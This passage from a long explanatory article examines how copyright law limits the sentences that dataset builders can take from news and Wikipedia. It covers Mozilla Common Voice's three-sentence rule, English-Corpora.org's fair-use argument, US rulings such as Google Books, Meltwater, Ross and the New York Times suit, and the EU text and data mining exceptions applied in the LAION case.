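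By default, the extraction tool also rejects sentences longer than fourteen words. The ferry sentence has twenty, so the tool would reject it even if the newspaper had released it under CC0. The limit is meant to help the people who read the sentences aloud and the computers that process the recordings, and has nothing to do with copyright.

Mozilla originally limited recordings to ten seconds because longer ones need more memory on the graphics processors used for training. Mozilla Foundation's *clip length expansion for common voice* announced an increase to fifteen seconds and a plan to relax the word limits for some languages. Its more recent *small batch sentence submission comes to common voice* asks for text that people can comfortably read in about fifteen seconds. But in December 2025, Common Voice's general guidance still required sentences "shorter than 15 words".

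Three sentences of at most fourteen words each come to at most 42 words per article. If Mozilla raises the word limit, it will take more text from each article under the same three-sentence rule. A sentence of fourteen words may still be protected in the EU, where the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* that eleven consecutive words can be protected.

### The Thai question about news sites

In 2021, a Thai contributor asked in *Scraping news sites/subtitles* whether the three-sentence rule could also apply to news sites and film subtitles. The contributor explained that Thai law gives no copyright in "daily news", meaning reports of facts, although the sites' own copyright notices might suggest otherwise. They also asked whether the project could treat those reports as public domain, and what percentage it could take from protected articles and subtitles.

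The first participant to reply told the Thai community not to use any of this text for now because too much was uncertain. Another participant believed that the three-sentence rule was a special arrangement with Wikipedia. They suggested looking for government press releases, which might be free of copyright in Thailand, as federal government works are in the United States.

A member of the project team then explained that Thai law was not enough because Common Voice is international and has to be careful with rules that apply in only one country. A Thai article might also be a translation of a British or American news agency's story, which could have its own copyright and terms of service. The project was therefore unlikely to accept a source that did not explicitly declare its text to be public domain or CC0.

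A contributor can easily miss the rights in a translated text because they can't tell from the words who owns them. In 2023 gofeel, in *Copyright violation issues on Korean sentences*, reported that Common Voice contained verses from a modern Korean Bible translation that was still in copyright. Another contributor compared a verse with two editions and found that it matched an older translation, whose copyright they understood to have expired. A Bible translation may be in copyright even though the original is not. Conversely, a Thai version of an agency story might be free of copyright in Thailand while the original is protected abroad.

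Relying on Thai law is a problem for local stories as well as translated ones. An Irish court would apply Irish law even to an entirely local story written by a reporter in Bangkok, so the Thai exemption would not help someone who published its sentences in Ireland.

Thai law also protects more news than the contributor's question might suggest. Nishimura & Asahi's *Thailand's First Supreme Court Judgment On Copyright Of News Related Work* (2019) describes a case in which an online news agency sued a financial information service for copying its articles, special reports and interviews. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency because the writers had used skill and judgement to research, select and analyse their material, which made their work more than news of the day. The ruling concerned full reports and does not decide whether copying three sentences would infringe. But a dataset builder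 using Thai news would have to separate plain reports from analysis, a distinction the Thai contributor had already called uncertain.

The refusal was about rights. News text was otherwise acceptable, and the Turkish dataset already included about 5,000 sentences from SETimes, a collection of news articles from south-eastern Europe.

### What Mozilla disclosed about its legal reasoning

The Thai contributor also asked how the rule could work for Wikipedia, whose writers keep the copyright in their text. The project team member suspected that the answer was fair use but had not been there when Mozilla made the decision. A colleague consulted the lawyers and replied that Mozilla does not share its internal legal analyses, adding only that Wikipedia releases its text under a licence intended to allow reuse.

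People connected with the project have given three different explanations. The 2019 announcement relied on fair use, which requires no permission. The reply to the Thai contributor cited Wikipedia's licence, which gives permission under certain conditions. *Sentence Approval Upvotes* refers to "a legal agreement".

An agreement with Wikimedia is the least convincing explanation. A representative of Wikimedia's data service notes in *Clarification regarding Wiki content* that dozens of people license a single Wikipedia article. The organisation that runs the site can't give up their rights for them. Mozilla also said in its announcement only that it had informed Wikimedia, not that the two had reached an agreement.

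Fair use is the best explanation for a limit on quantity, since the CC BY-SA licence already lets people copy whole articles if they follow its conditions. But Mozilla has not explained why it set the limit at three sentences, so a dataset builder who adopts the same limit cannot tell whether the lawyers saw three as the legal maximum or as a cautious choice.

### Short articles, foreign law and the CC0 label

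A limit of three sentences takes very little from a long article but could take all of a short one. The tool's published settings include a minimum sentence length but no minimum article length. In Mozilla's defence, very short encyclopedia entries often contain only plain facts, such as the district and population of a village, and the filters will reject some of the sentences. A three-sentence news item could have more of its writer's own style. A dataset builder could avoid the problem by skipping articles with fewer than thirty sentences, so that three are never more than a tenth of the article, but this would exclude text from smaller languages, which have little available.

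Mozilla's reliance on fair use is harder to reconcile with what it told the Thai contributor. If a project with users around the world cannot depend on Thai law, it should not depend only on American law either. Mozilla has a partial answer, because as an American organisation it can reasonably assess its own copying under American law. People who download the dataset elsewhere often won't need a copyright exception, because many of the sentences, such as "The following four referee pairs were selected" in the English datasheet, are too ordinary to be protected.

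That answer does not cover every sentence, because by the reasoning of *Meltwater*, a set of 1.5 million is bound to include some original ones. Yet when a contributor raised doubts in *Extending our sentence collection capabilities*, a Mozilla employee replied that the legal team had approved the process and that the dataset "remains Public Domain worldwide". Fair use cannot put text in the public domain, even in the United States, because the text remains under copyright.

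The CC0 label creates a further problem because CC BY-SA requires people who reuse Wikipedia's text to credit it and share any adaptation under the same licence, while CC0 has neither condition. Taking a short extract does not change the licence. The CC0 label is harmless on an unoriginal sentence, which needs no licence, but only the person who wrote an original sentence can give up the rights to it.

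The CC0 label does not clearly distinguish the borrowed text from what the project and its volunteers own, such as the recordings. Mozilla could defensibly argue that CC0 covers only what they own and that fair use covers the text. However, *Bengali Common Voice Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) states that the project distributes all of its prompts under CC0, including those from Wikipedia. In *the new common voice sentence collector*, the Mozilla Foundation even describes Wikipedia as a CC0 resource. In 2024 a forum user, sawyer_sawyer, wanted to use only the sentences and asked whether CC0 covered the Wikipedia text. The reply was a link to another discussion.

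Someone who wants only the text has a weaker case for relying on Mozilla's legal reasoning, because they are not using the sentences to teach a machine how speech sounds. They would also struggle to comply with Wikipedia's licence instead, because the English datasheet lists the source of the 1.5 million sentences as "wiki" and does not identify the articles to credit. The datasheet also forbids re-hosting or re-sharing the dataset, which seems inconsistent with CC0 and would have to rest on a contract with the person downloading it.

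Other dataset builders have kept the licences separate. Kamoi explained in *LICENCE issue* that users of the WiCE dataset must apply CC BY-SA to the parts based on Wikipedia, although the annotations have a different licence. Common Voice could do the same and link to each article, but its users would lose the simple terms that Mozilla wanted.

An earlier proposal would have avoided the conflict. Bertrand's *Retrieving Wikipedia content under CC0 licence* (2018) described a script that collected text only from Wikipedia writers who had released their contributions under CC0, leaving out translations and passages that mixed in other people's work. This gives a much firmer basis for the CC0 label than limiting the number of sentences per article, although few writers release their contributions this way.

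### Sentences that Mozilla removed

Mozilla has been stricter with text that contributors submit themselves. According to *Licensing and contribution to Common Voice*, it refused Icelandic text licensed under CC BY, although a contributor had offered to include the required credit in a file with the download. Martín, who worked on the project at Mozilla, told contributors to use only public-domain text because the fair-use approach was only for some large sources.

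Contributors have still submitted protected text, often under a false or mistaken claim that it was free to use. The table gives examples from two pages of reports, *Sentence collector copyright issues* and its continuation. In each example, the project removed the sentences or agreed to.

| Language | Source | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | *The Lord of the Rings* | Book still in copyright |
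| Japanese | A supposedly public domain corpus | Lines from well-known cartoons and games |
| Swedish | More than 1,000 sentences from Tatoeba, a collection of example sentences | CC BY licence |
| Swedish | Subtitles of *The Big Lebowski* | Film still in copyright |
| Cantonese | At least 200 sentences from a fan site about buses | CC BY-SA licence |
| Chinese | A government press conference | Wikisource had already deleted the transcript over copyright |

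The bus site used the same type of licence as Wikipedia, so Mozilla did not treat small amounts of CC BY-SA text as generally acceptable, even when each extract was only a sentence long.

Removing sentences late can also waste volunteers' work. Mozilla's lawyers decided that the Japanese corpus was unsuitable, and the project planned to remove its sentences from the submission tool, the recording site and the dataset. When another Japanese source came under suspicion, a contributor worried that deleting it would leave fewer than 5,000 sentences, stop new recordings and make existing ones unusable. Mozilla also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In September 2026, a contributor to Mozilla's forum was still asking whether the project could remove a sentence completely instead of only adding it to a list of reported sentences.

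### What contributors can submit now

Contributors can write their own sentences or submit copyright-free text, with a citation so that others can check it. Mozilla does not accept sentences that AI tools have written or translated. Two people must approve each sentence.

The project still directs people to the extraction tool for Wikipedia, but not every language team has used it. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes a team that wrote its own program to extract about 27,000 sentences from the Pashto Wikipedia, of which about 5,000 passed review. Such a team has to enforce the three-sentence limit itself, a risk Mozilla wanted to avoid by refusing contributors' own exports.

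A newspaper that wants its sentences in Common Voice can release them under CC0, using a form that Common Voice's *Community Playbook* offers copyright owners. The Irish paper could sign the form for a thousand short sentences from its archive and would not need to limit how many came from each article. It would have to leave out any text whose rights it doesn't own, such as agency stories and freelance work whose authors had kept their copyright.

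## English-Corpora.org and American fair use

Mozilla has never published the legal reasoning behind its limit of three sentences per article. English-Corpora.org, a set of searchable text collections for linguists, also relies on American fair use and explains its argument on its website. Mark Davies, who was a linguist at Brigham Young University, created most of the collections. The best known is the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), which contains a billion words of text published between 1990 and 2019. Another, News on the Web, consists of articles from online newspapers and magazines.

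Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors when they decide whether a use is fair:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the work
3. the amount taken, and how substantial it is in relation to the whole work
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value

Courts weigh the factors together, so a use can be fair even if one or two factors count against it. They often ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.

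### The site's argument under each factor

The site's operators first argue that users see little of the original text. Most users see charts of how often a word or phrase occurs. When they look at the text, they see their search term with a few words on either side. The site logs all access and limits the number of searches per day, so the operators think it would be difficult to piece together even one paragraph. They call this the "snippet defense", after the short extracts in Google Books, and say that two specialist copyright lawyers agreed with them.

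The operators describe the purpose of their use as strictly academic. On the nature of the works, they point out that more than 80% of the corpus comes from TV transcripts, newspapers, magazines and academic journals, which they class as non-creative. They see little or no market harm, because someone who wants to read an article would not look for it in a tool built to count words.

The market argument is the strongest of the four. A linguist who searches for "limped" gets lines from hundreds of unrelated articles, which nobody would use as a substitute for reading the news.

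The other three need qualification. The operators acknowledge that businesses buy data from the corpora for language processing, which is hard to call strictly academic. Courts give factual works less protection than fiction, but news articles still contain original expression, and some of the site's other collections consist of dialogue from films and soap operas.

The displays can also be longer than "a few words". According to an earlier description of the interface, it showed 40 to 60 words around the search term, and 180 to 200 in an expanded view. The ordinary view would show the whole ferry sentence and probably part of the sentences around it. The expanded view would show more than a quarter of a 700-word article, and at least 60% of a 300-word one.

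### The download with missing words

The site's argument depends on users never getting full texts, and its operators have said that the limited displays are the only reason their use is legal. Yet the project also distributes text for download. In *Copyright question again*, a message to other corpus builders, Davies (2015) reported that he had been sharing full-text data from COCA and another corpus without trouble. The text was "slightly altered to avoid copyright problems".

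The alteration reportedly removes ten words in every 200. The published figures for COHA, a historical corpus on the same site, roughly fit this. LINGUIST List's *COHA Full-Text Data* (2015) announced a download of 385 million words, and the site lists the corpus at 400 million. Removing 5% would leave 380 million. But rounding or a different way of counting words could also explain the difference, so this is only weak confirmation.

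If the rule removes ten words in every 200, it leaves 95% of the text, in runs of up to 190 words. A 700-word article loses 30 or 40 words. An article of fewer than 190 words may lose none, depending on where the counting starts.

Most individual sentences remain intact. A ten-word gap overlaps a twenty-word sentence only if the sentence starts at one of 29 positions in each block of 200 words, so the ferry sentence has a better than 85% chance of remaining complete. The gap would remove all of its most original phrase, "that had outlived two owners and a fire", only 1.5% of the time.

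The gaps do make the download unpleasant to read and useless to anyone who needs an exact copy, such as a rival news archive. They also stop a language model from memorising a long article word for word from this source alone. Losing one word in twenty hardly affects most linguistic research.

However, readers can still follow the story and often guess what is missing. Anyone with access to the website could also find the missing words by searching for the words just before a gap. The daily search limit would prevent anyone from filling all of the roughly five million gaps in a billion-word corpus this way, but a 700-word article has only three or four.

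Contracts restrict the downloads more than the gaps do. According to University of Virginia Library's *Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA)*, each customer's copy contains a small unique change that identifies the customer, and automated searches check daily for leaked copies. The terms that Gonzaga University lists for its copy, in Davies's *The Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA)* (2008), forbid sharing the data outside the university or using it to create products for sale. They also forbid making a "substantial" portion available, defined as 50,000 words or more, which equals 2,500 sentences the length of the ferry example. This threshold is only a contract term, like the character cap in Meltwater's English licence.

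These restrictions help the project's case because they keep the text among researchers and away from newspaper readers. But the site's published argument relies on users seeing only a few dozen words at a time, so it cannot justify a download that gives them 95% of every article.

### What protected Google's snippets

The comparison with Google Books fits the search page well. Google scanned more than 20 million library books without asking the authors. Anyone could search the full text, but the results showed only snippets of books in copyright. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that both the scanning and the snippets were fair use. In 2016, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

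Google's limits were much stricter than a cap on the length of each extract:

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or about three lines.
- A search showed at most three snippets from a book, and repeating it showed the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten.
- It showed no snippets from books such as dictionaries and cookbooks, where a short extract might be all the reader needed.

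The Authors Guild's researchers spent weeks trying to get around these limits and recovered at most 16% of a book, in scattered pieces. The court said a continuous passage of that size would have raised a very different question.

Google had copied every word of each book. On the third factor, the court reasoned that a search tool needs the complete text, and that how much the public can see matters more than how much Google copied. It also accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets. Its example was a student who needs the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds it in a snippet and no longer needs the biography. But the year is a fact, so the author has no right to be paid for it.

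English-Corpora.org's search page has much in common with Google Books. It needs whole articles to count words, serves a different purpose from reading, and shows only short passages. Its fair use argument is weaker because newspaper articles are short. A passage of 200 words can be most of a news story, while a Google snippet of an eighth of a page is a tiny part of a 300-page book. Google didn't show snippets from cookbooks because one could contain a whole recipe, and the same reasoning would apply to news briefs.

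The comparison with Google doesn't hold for the download, which hides a twentieth of the text and has no snippet limit. Google permanently blocked more than a fifth of each book from view, on top of its other limits.

### Why Meltwater's excerpts lost

Two years before the Google ruling, a federal trial judge in New York ruled on short extracts from news. Meltwater, the monitoring service that also lost in England, sent similar reports to its American customers. A typical entry included up to about 300 characters from an article's opening and about 140 characters around the search term. Together, they were about as long as four ferry sentences.

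The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, sued Meltwater over 33 articles. Judge Denise Cote rejected its fair-use defence in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). The two companies settled a few months later, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

Meltwater argued that it ran a search engine that led people to the news, but its customers clicked through to the AP articles only about 0.08% of the time. Cote concluded that Meltwater worked like a traditional clipping service, which customers paid for instead of reading the articles.

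The courts probably decided the two cases differently more because of the purpose of the extracts than because of their length. Google showed enough of a book for people to decide whether they wanted it. Meltwater's customers wanted to know what the press was reporting about them, and they could often learn that from the extracts.

The choice of extract mattered too. Google's snippets came from wherever the search term appeared, while Meltwater always took the article's opening, which was most likely to contain the main news. Cote found that Meltwater had copied between 4.5% and 61% of each disputed article, and that the high percentages came from short articles.

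AP already sold licences to companies that distributed its news, including Meltwater's competitors, so Meltwater's unpaid use also threatened an existing market.

The search page at English-Corpora.org is much closer to Google than to Meltwater in purpose and market. Its users study language, its extracts come from anywhere in an article, and it does not replace a news service. It resembles Meltwater mainly because its articles are short, and its operators could address this by shrinking the expanded view for short texts.

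A later ruling, *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), is more worrying for the download. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and let its clients search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court that had ruled for Google found that the clips were not fair use, because they gave clients nearly everything they might want from Fox's programmes. Fox had not challenged the search function. A project with a lawful search tool can therefore still infringe by supplying too much material alongside it.

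The COCA download has a different audience from TVEyes, since linguists buy it to study language rather than to read old news. But newspapers also license their archives for text analysis, which is the download's purpose. A dataset builder who removes ten words in every 200 would have to defend the release mainly on its research purpose and contractual restrictions, because the deletion adds very little to a fair use defense.

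### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Companies that train models often don't show the public any of the text they copied. The first American appeals court to rule on copying for AI training considered whether this supports fair use, in a case about short legal summaries.

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to judicial opinions. Each headnote summarises one point of law, and Westlaw's editors try to keep it to 800 characters. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

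Ross's non-generative system returned passages from opinions, which nobody owns, and never displayed a headnote. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its service the following year because of the cost of the case.

#### Originality of the summaries

On appeal, Ross framed the first issue as whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" could be copyrighted, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, thought protection depended on how closely a headnote followed the opinion. But by February 2025 he had decided that distilling an opinion could itself be creative, and he compared the editor to a sculptor, as the ABA Journal reported. He found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of the 21,787 disputed headnotes and left the rest for trial.

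The appeals court agreed on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes had a "creative spark". None of the 2,243 headnotes repeated a judge's exact words, so the court left open whether one that did would qualify.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection also matters for news, because a court that applies merger narrowly will protect more plain sentences. There are few ways to say briefly that a ferry returned to harbour on Tuesday, though such a sentence would probably be original on either approach.

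#### Fair use at trial and on appeal

Both courts rejected Ross's fair-use defence, but they disagreed about the amount.

| Factor | Trial court, 2025 | Appeals court, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favoured Thomson Reuters | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favoured Ross | Slightly favoured Ross |
| Amount | Favoured Ross | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Market | Favoured Thomson Reuters | Favoured Thomson Reuters |

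Bibas had applied the reasoning from Google Books. The law firm FKKS explains that he decided the third fair use factor in Ross's favor because Ross had not made any headnotes accessible to the public. Another firm, Jenner & Block, notes that he considered headnotes less creative than a novel and stressed that he was ruling only on non-generative AI.

The appeals court asked instead whether Ross had taken more than it needed. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the ruling, describes Ross's argument that it used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That percentage seems to cover all the headnotes in dispute, since the 2,243 are only 0.008%.) The court was not persuaded, because Ross's contractors could have written questions from ten million free opinions and because each headnote was a complete work in itself.

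One sentence from each of a million articles is a tiny part of a newspaper's archive, but courts may look at each article separately, so measuring a length limit against the whole archive may be a mistake.

In considering the purpose of the copying, the court accepted that keeping the headnotes hidden inside a training process arguably made a slight difference. But Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a competing tool that did the same. Google's search tool could send readers to the books, while Ross hoped to replace Westlaw. The contractors had used headnotes because they made it easy to write questions, but the court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

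Similarly, dataset builders often choose news because it is plentiful, recent and free to crawl. As with the right to quote, their case for fair use is weaker if public-domain or openly licensed text would have worked as well.

The ruling is limited because Ross was a direct competitor, its product did not generate text, and the decision binds only the federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. A company that trains a general language model on news could argue that its case differs on the first two points, though this would be harder if the model answers questions about the news.

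Ross asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026. Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

### The New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft

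The main American case on news and generative AI is still undecided. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had copied millions of its articles to build their products. Other news publishers brought similar claims. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen cases, including some by book authors, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan.

Stein also ruled that month on the companies' early motions to dismiss the news cases. He let the main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that the companies contributed to infringement by their users, but dismissed some claims about unfair competition and the removal of copyright information. He did not decide in these rulings whether training is fair use.

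#### The verbatim output

The Times filed its complaint with 100 examples of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, reproducing long passages of Times articles almost word for word. The newspaper typically gave the model the beginning of an article, which the model then continued. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had used prompts that no ordinary user would write.

The examples are good evidence that the model had memorised those articles, but poor evidence of how often customers receive them. OpenAI has since tried to measure that frequency. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one for every 830,000 chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

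The figure comes from one side's expert, and it depends on what counts as verbatim. A search for long exact matches would miss an answer that changed every tenth word. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* also reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chat records and for concealing tools that could search its training data.

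If a dataset contains an article only as shuffled sentences, a model trained on it can't learn which sentence comes next, so it should be much less likely to reproduce several paragraphs, though it can still memorise a single sentence.

#### The pending decision on fair use

In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the articles and do not reproduce them. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the news publishers argue in a 76-page response that training is not fair use, and neither is retrieval, where a chatbot fetches articles to answer a question. The publishers also deny that putting articles online gave the companies implied permission to copy them.

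The US government has sided with OpenAI and Microsoft on training, taking the view that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief that supports neither side. According to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, Wikimedia considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

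That distinction is fairly consistent with the older cases. A chatbot that repeats the opening of this morning's article serves much the same purpose as Meltwater's reports. Training is harder to compare with any of those cases, because most of what a model learns is not the wording of a particular article.

Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November 2026, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). No ruling on fair use had been reported by early December, although Rijo notes that OpenAI's own account of the case lists two orders this year that narrowed the claims.

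The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, and they want damages for each article. American law sets minimum statutory damages of $750 per infringed work if the owner registered it in time. At that rate, damages for 10.8 million separate works would total $8.1 billion, though a court might count many articles together as one compilation. Because these damages depend on the number of works, not the number of words, a dataset with one original sentence from each of a million articles could in theory be riskier than one with a thousand complete articles.

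### Two rulings on training with books

Two California judges ruled on training with whole books in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he suggested that other authors could win by showing that AI-written books would flood the market. Several briefs in the OpenAI case now dispute that theory, which lawyers call market dilution.

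In *Kadrey*, Meta's Llama models produced no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. This helped Meta show that its models did not replace the books. The ferry sentence is shorter, at 20 words, but Chhabria did not treat 50 words as a limit below which copying is always lawful.

### No safe number of words

New Languages for NLP's *Corpus Documentation*, a training resource for corpus builders, states that less than 10% of a work, or one chapter of a book, counts as fair use for education in the United States. The Copyright Act contains no such rule. A trial judge used that benchmark in a dispute over electronic course readings at Georgia State University, but in 2014 an appeals court held that this was a mistake because judges must assess the amount copied case by case.

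The Supreme Court had already rejected a fair-use defence for short quotations in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). A magazine had quoted about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, a manuscript of about 200,000 words. This was 0.15% of the text, but the magazine had chosen the most newsworthy passages and published them before the authorised extract could appear.

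The amount taken does not predict the results in these cases:

| Case | Amount copied | Amount shown to others | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harper & Row*, 1985 | About 300 words | About 300 words | No |
| *AP v. Meltwater*, 2013 | Whole articles | 4.5–61% of each article | No |
| *Authors Guild v. Google*, 2015 | Whole books | Snippets, at most 16% with great effort | Yes |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 2025–2026 | 2,243 headnotes | None | No |
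| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, 2025 | Whole books | No infringing output claimed | Yes for training, no for the pirated library |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025 | Whole books | About 50 words at most | Yes, on the evidence in that case |

A length limit can still help a fair-use argument. Suppose a university publishes, for language research, one randomly chosen sentence from each of a million news articles, skipping headlines, openings and very short items. The articles were already public and largely factual, the file contains little of each one, and nobody could use it to follow the news. The university would have a good fair-use argument in the United States, stronger than its argument under the European right to quote.

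The same file would be harder to defend if a company sold it to AI developers who would otherwise pay newspapers for text, because the commercial purpose and the lost licence fees would count against the company. Even the university would have to explain why it needed to copy the whole articles.

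## LAION, Like Company and the EU exception for text and data mining

EU law gives a university a more direct legal basis for copying whole articles than American fair use does. Two exceptions in Directive 2019/790, which also created the press publishers' right, let people copy protected texts for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. This definition clearly covers a program that counts how often reporters describe ships as people, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers training a chatbot.

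Neither exception sets a word limit, so someone who meets the conditions may copy the whole ferry report and every other article on the newspaper's site.

### Articles 3 and 4 compared

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and archives | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose of the mining | Scientific research | Any |
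| Access | They must have lawful access to the works | The works must be lawfully accessible |
| Keeping the copies | Stored securely, for research and for checking its results | Only as long as the mining requires |
| Opt-out | None | Owners can reserve the use of their works |
| Contract terms that forbid mining | Unenforceable | Not overridden by the directive |

A research organisation has to work on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public interest mission that an EU country recognises. A company with decisive influence over the organisation must not get preferential access to the results. Most universities qualify, unlike most AI companies. A university can also use Article 4, for example when a project is not scientific research.

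Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, lawful access includes access through subscriptions, open-access licences and free availability online. A builder therefore has lawful access to the ferry report if the Irish paper publishes it without a paywall. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google* would exclude obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and copying that bypasses technical protection.

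The difference in storage rules matters to a dataset builder who wants to keep the original pages in case a better sentence splitter becomes available. A university can argue that it needs the pages for research or to let others verify its results. A company that relies on Article 4 has to show that it is still mining them, which is hard to do if it keeps them only for possible later use. The Leipzig project deletes the original articles, which would satisfy either rule.

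The last row of the table applies to website terms. A newspaper cannot use its terms to stop a university from mining under Article 3, although it may take proportionate steps to protect its servers, such as slowing down a crawler that sends too many requests. If a company has agreed to terms that forbid crawling, the directive does not override them.

### Permission to copy and permission to publish

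Both exceptions apply to "reproductions" and "extractions". An extraction is a transfer of material out of a protected database. Neither article mentions making works available to the public, which a builder does by posting a dataset for download.

Both exceptions apply to the press publishers' right, which includes a right over making available, but they limit that right only "for reproductions" and extractions. They therefore do not give dataset builders permission to publish. EU countries cannot freely add that permission themselves, because the CJEU held in *Pelham* that countries may not create exceptions outside the directives.

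The argument for limited sharing is better. Article 3 lets researchers keep copies for "the verification of research results", and other researchers can hardly verify a result without seeing the data. The recitals leave peer review and joint research to an older, optional exception for scientific research in Directive 2001/29. Countries can therefore allow some sharing between researchers, but the directive does not create a right to publish.

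Germany uses that option in section 60d of its copyright statute. Non-commercial researchers may share their mining copies with a defined group for joint research, and with individuals who check the quality of the work. They must stop sharing once the research or the check is finished. Because of these conditions, the Mannheim institute restricts its shuffled 20cbt corpus to members of one project and requires them to delete it afterwards.

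A different provision of German law, Section 60c, lets non-commercial researchers share up to 15% of a work with a defined group for the members' own research. If the ferry report has 400 words, they could share 60 words, or three sentences as long as the ferry sentence. This is similar to Common Voice's limit, but Section 60c does not cover a project that offers its text to everyone. The number of words allowed also depends on the article's length, so three sentences from a 200-word report could be too many.

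A European builder of a public sentence dataset therefore needs one legal ground for copying the articles and another for publishing the sentences. Article 3 or 4 can justify copying a million full articles to analyse them and select sentences. A length limit can help the builder argue that copyright does not protect the published sentences, but it makes no difference to the earlier copying, which the mining exceptions allow at any length.

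The first step also carries some legal risk. A builder who downloads articles only to split them up and republish the pieces may struggle to show that the copying was for analysis. This is easier to show if the program analyses the text, such as by identifying languages, counting words or detecting duplicates, than if it only removes menus and splits sentences. The rulings on the German dataset builder LAION offer the best guidance so far on what counts as analysis.

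### What LAION copied and what it released

LAION is a non-profit association in Hamburg that builds free datasets for AI research. Its LAION-5B dataset pairs 5.85 billion web addresses of images with short descriptions. Developers have used it to train image generators. The dataset contains no image files, so users have to download the images themselves.

LAION still had to copy the images to build the dataset. It took image addresses and descriptions from existing web data, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the description matched. If it matched well enough, LAION added the address and description to the dataset.

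One of those images was by the photographer Robert Kneschke. LAION had downloaded a watermarked preview of it from a picture agency's website. The agency's terms of use prohibited using automated programs to download or scrape its content. Kneschke sued over the copy LAION made for the check.

LAION's dataset resembles the safer format for annotated news described earlier, in which a builder publishes labels and web addresses but no sentences. But LAION also published the image descriptions, which somebody had written. Kneschke's claim concerned his photograph, so the Hamburg courts did not decide whether LAION could publish billions of these short descriptions.

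### The Hamburg rulings of 2024 and 2025

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim on 27 September 2024. It first ruled out the exemption for temporary copies, which Infopaq had relied on in Denmark. LAION had deliberately downloaded the image to analyse it, so the copy was not a passing side effect of another process.

The court then found that comparing an image with its description was mining, because it produced information about how the two were related. The court treated building a dataset and training a model as separate acts. The possibility that someone might later use LAION's dataset to train a generator that competed with photographers did not change the purpose of the download.

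The court decided the case on the research exception. Kneschke argued that collecting links is not research. The court answered that research includes the groundwork for later discoveries, and that LAION had built the dataset for such use and released it free of charge. Commercial developers could also download it, but this did not make LAION's purpose commercial. Kneschke also pointed to LAION's ties with AI companies, but he did not show that any of them both controlled LAION and received preferential access to its results.

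This reasoning suits academic builders of news corpora well. Like LAION, the Leipzig project prepares data for later research and gives it away. A university that copied the ferry report to measure how often words occur together would have an even clearer research purpose than LAION did.

On 10 December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It held that LAION could rely on the general mining exception as well as the one for research. This matters to dataset builders outside universities because companies can use the general exception. The court also allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so its reading may not be final.

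### Whether a machine can read ordinary language

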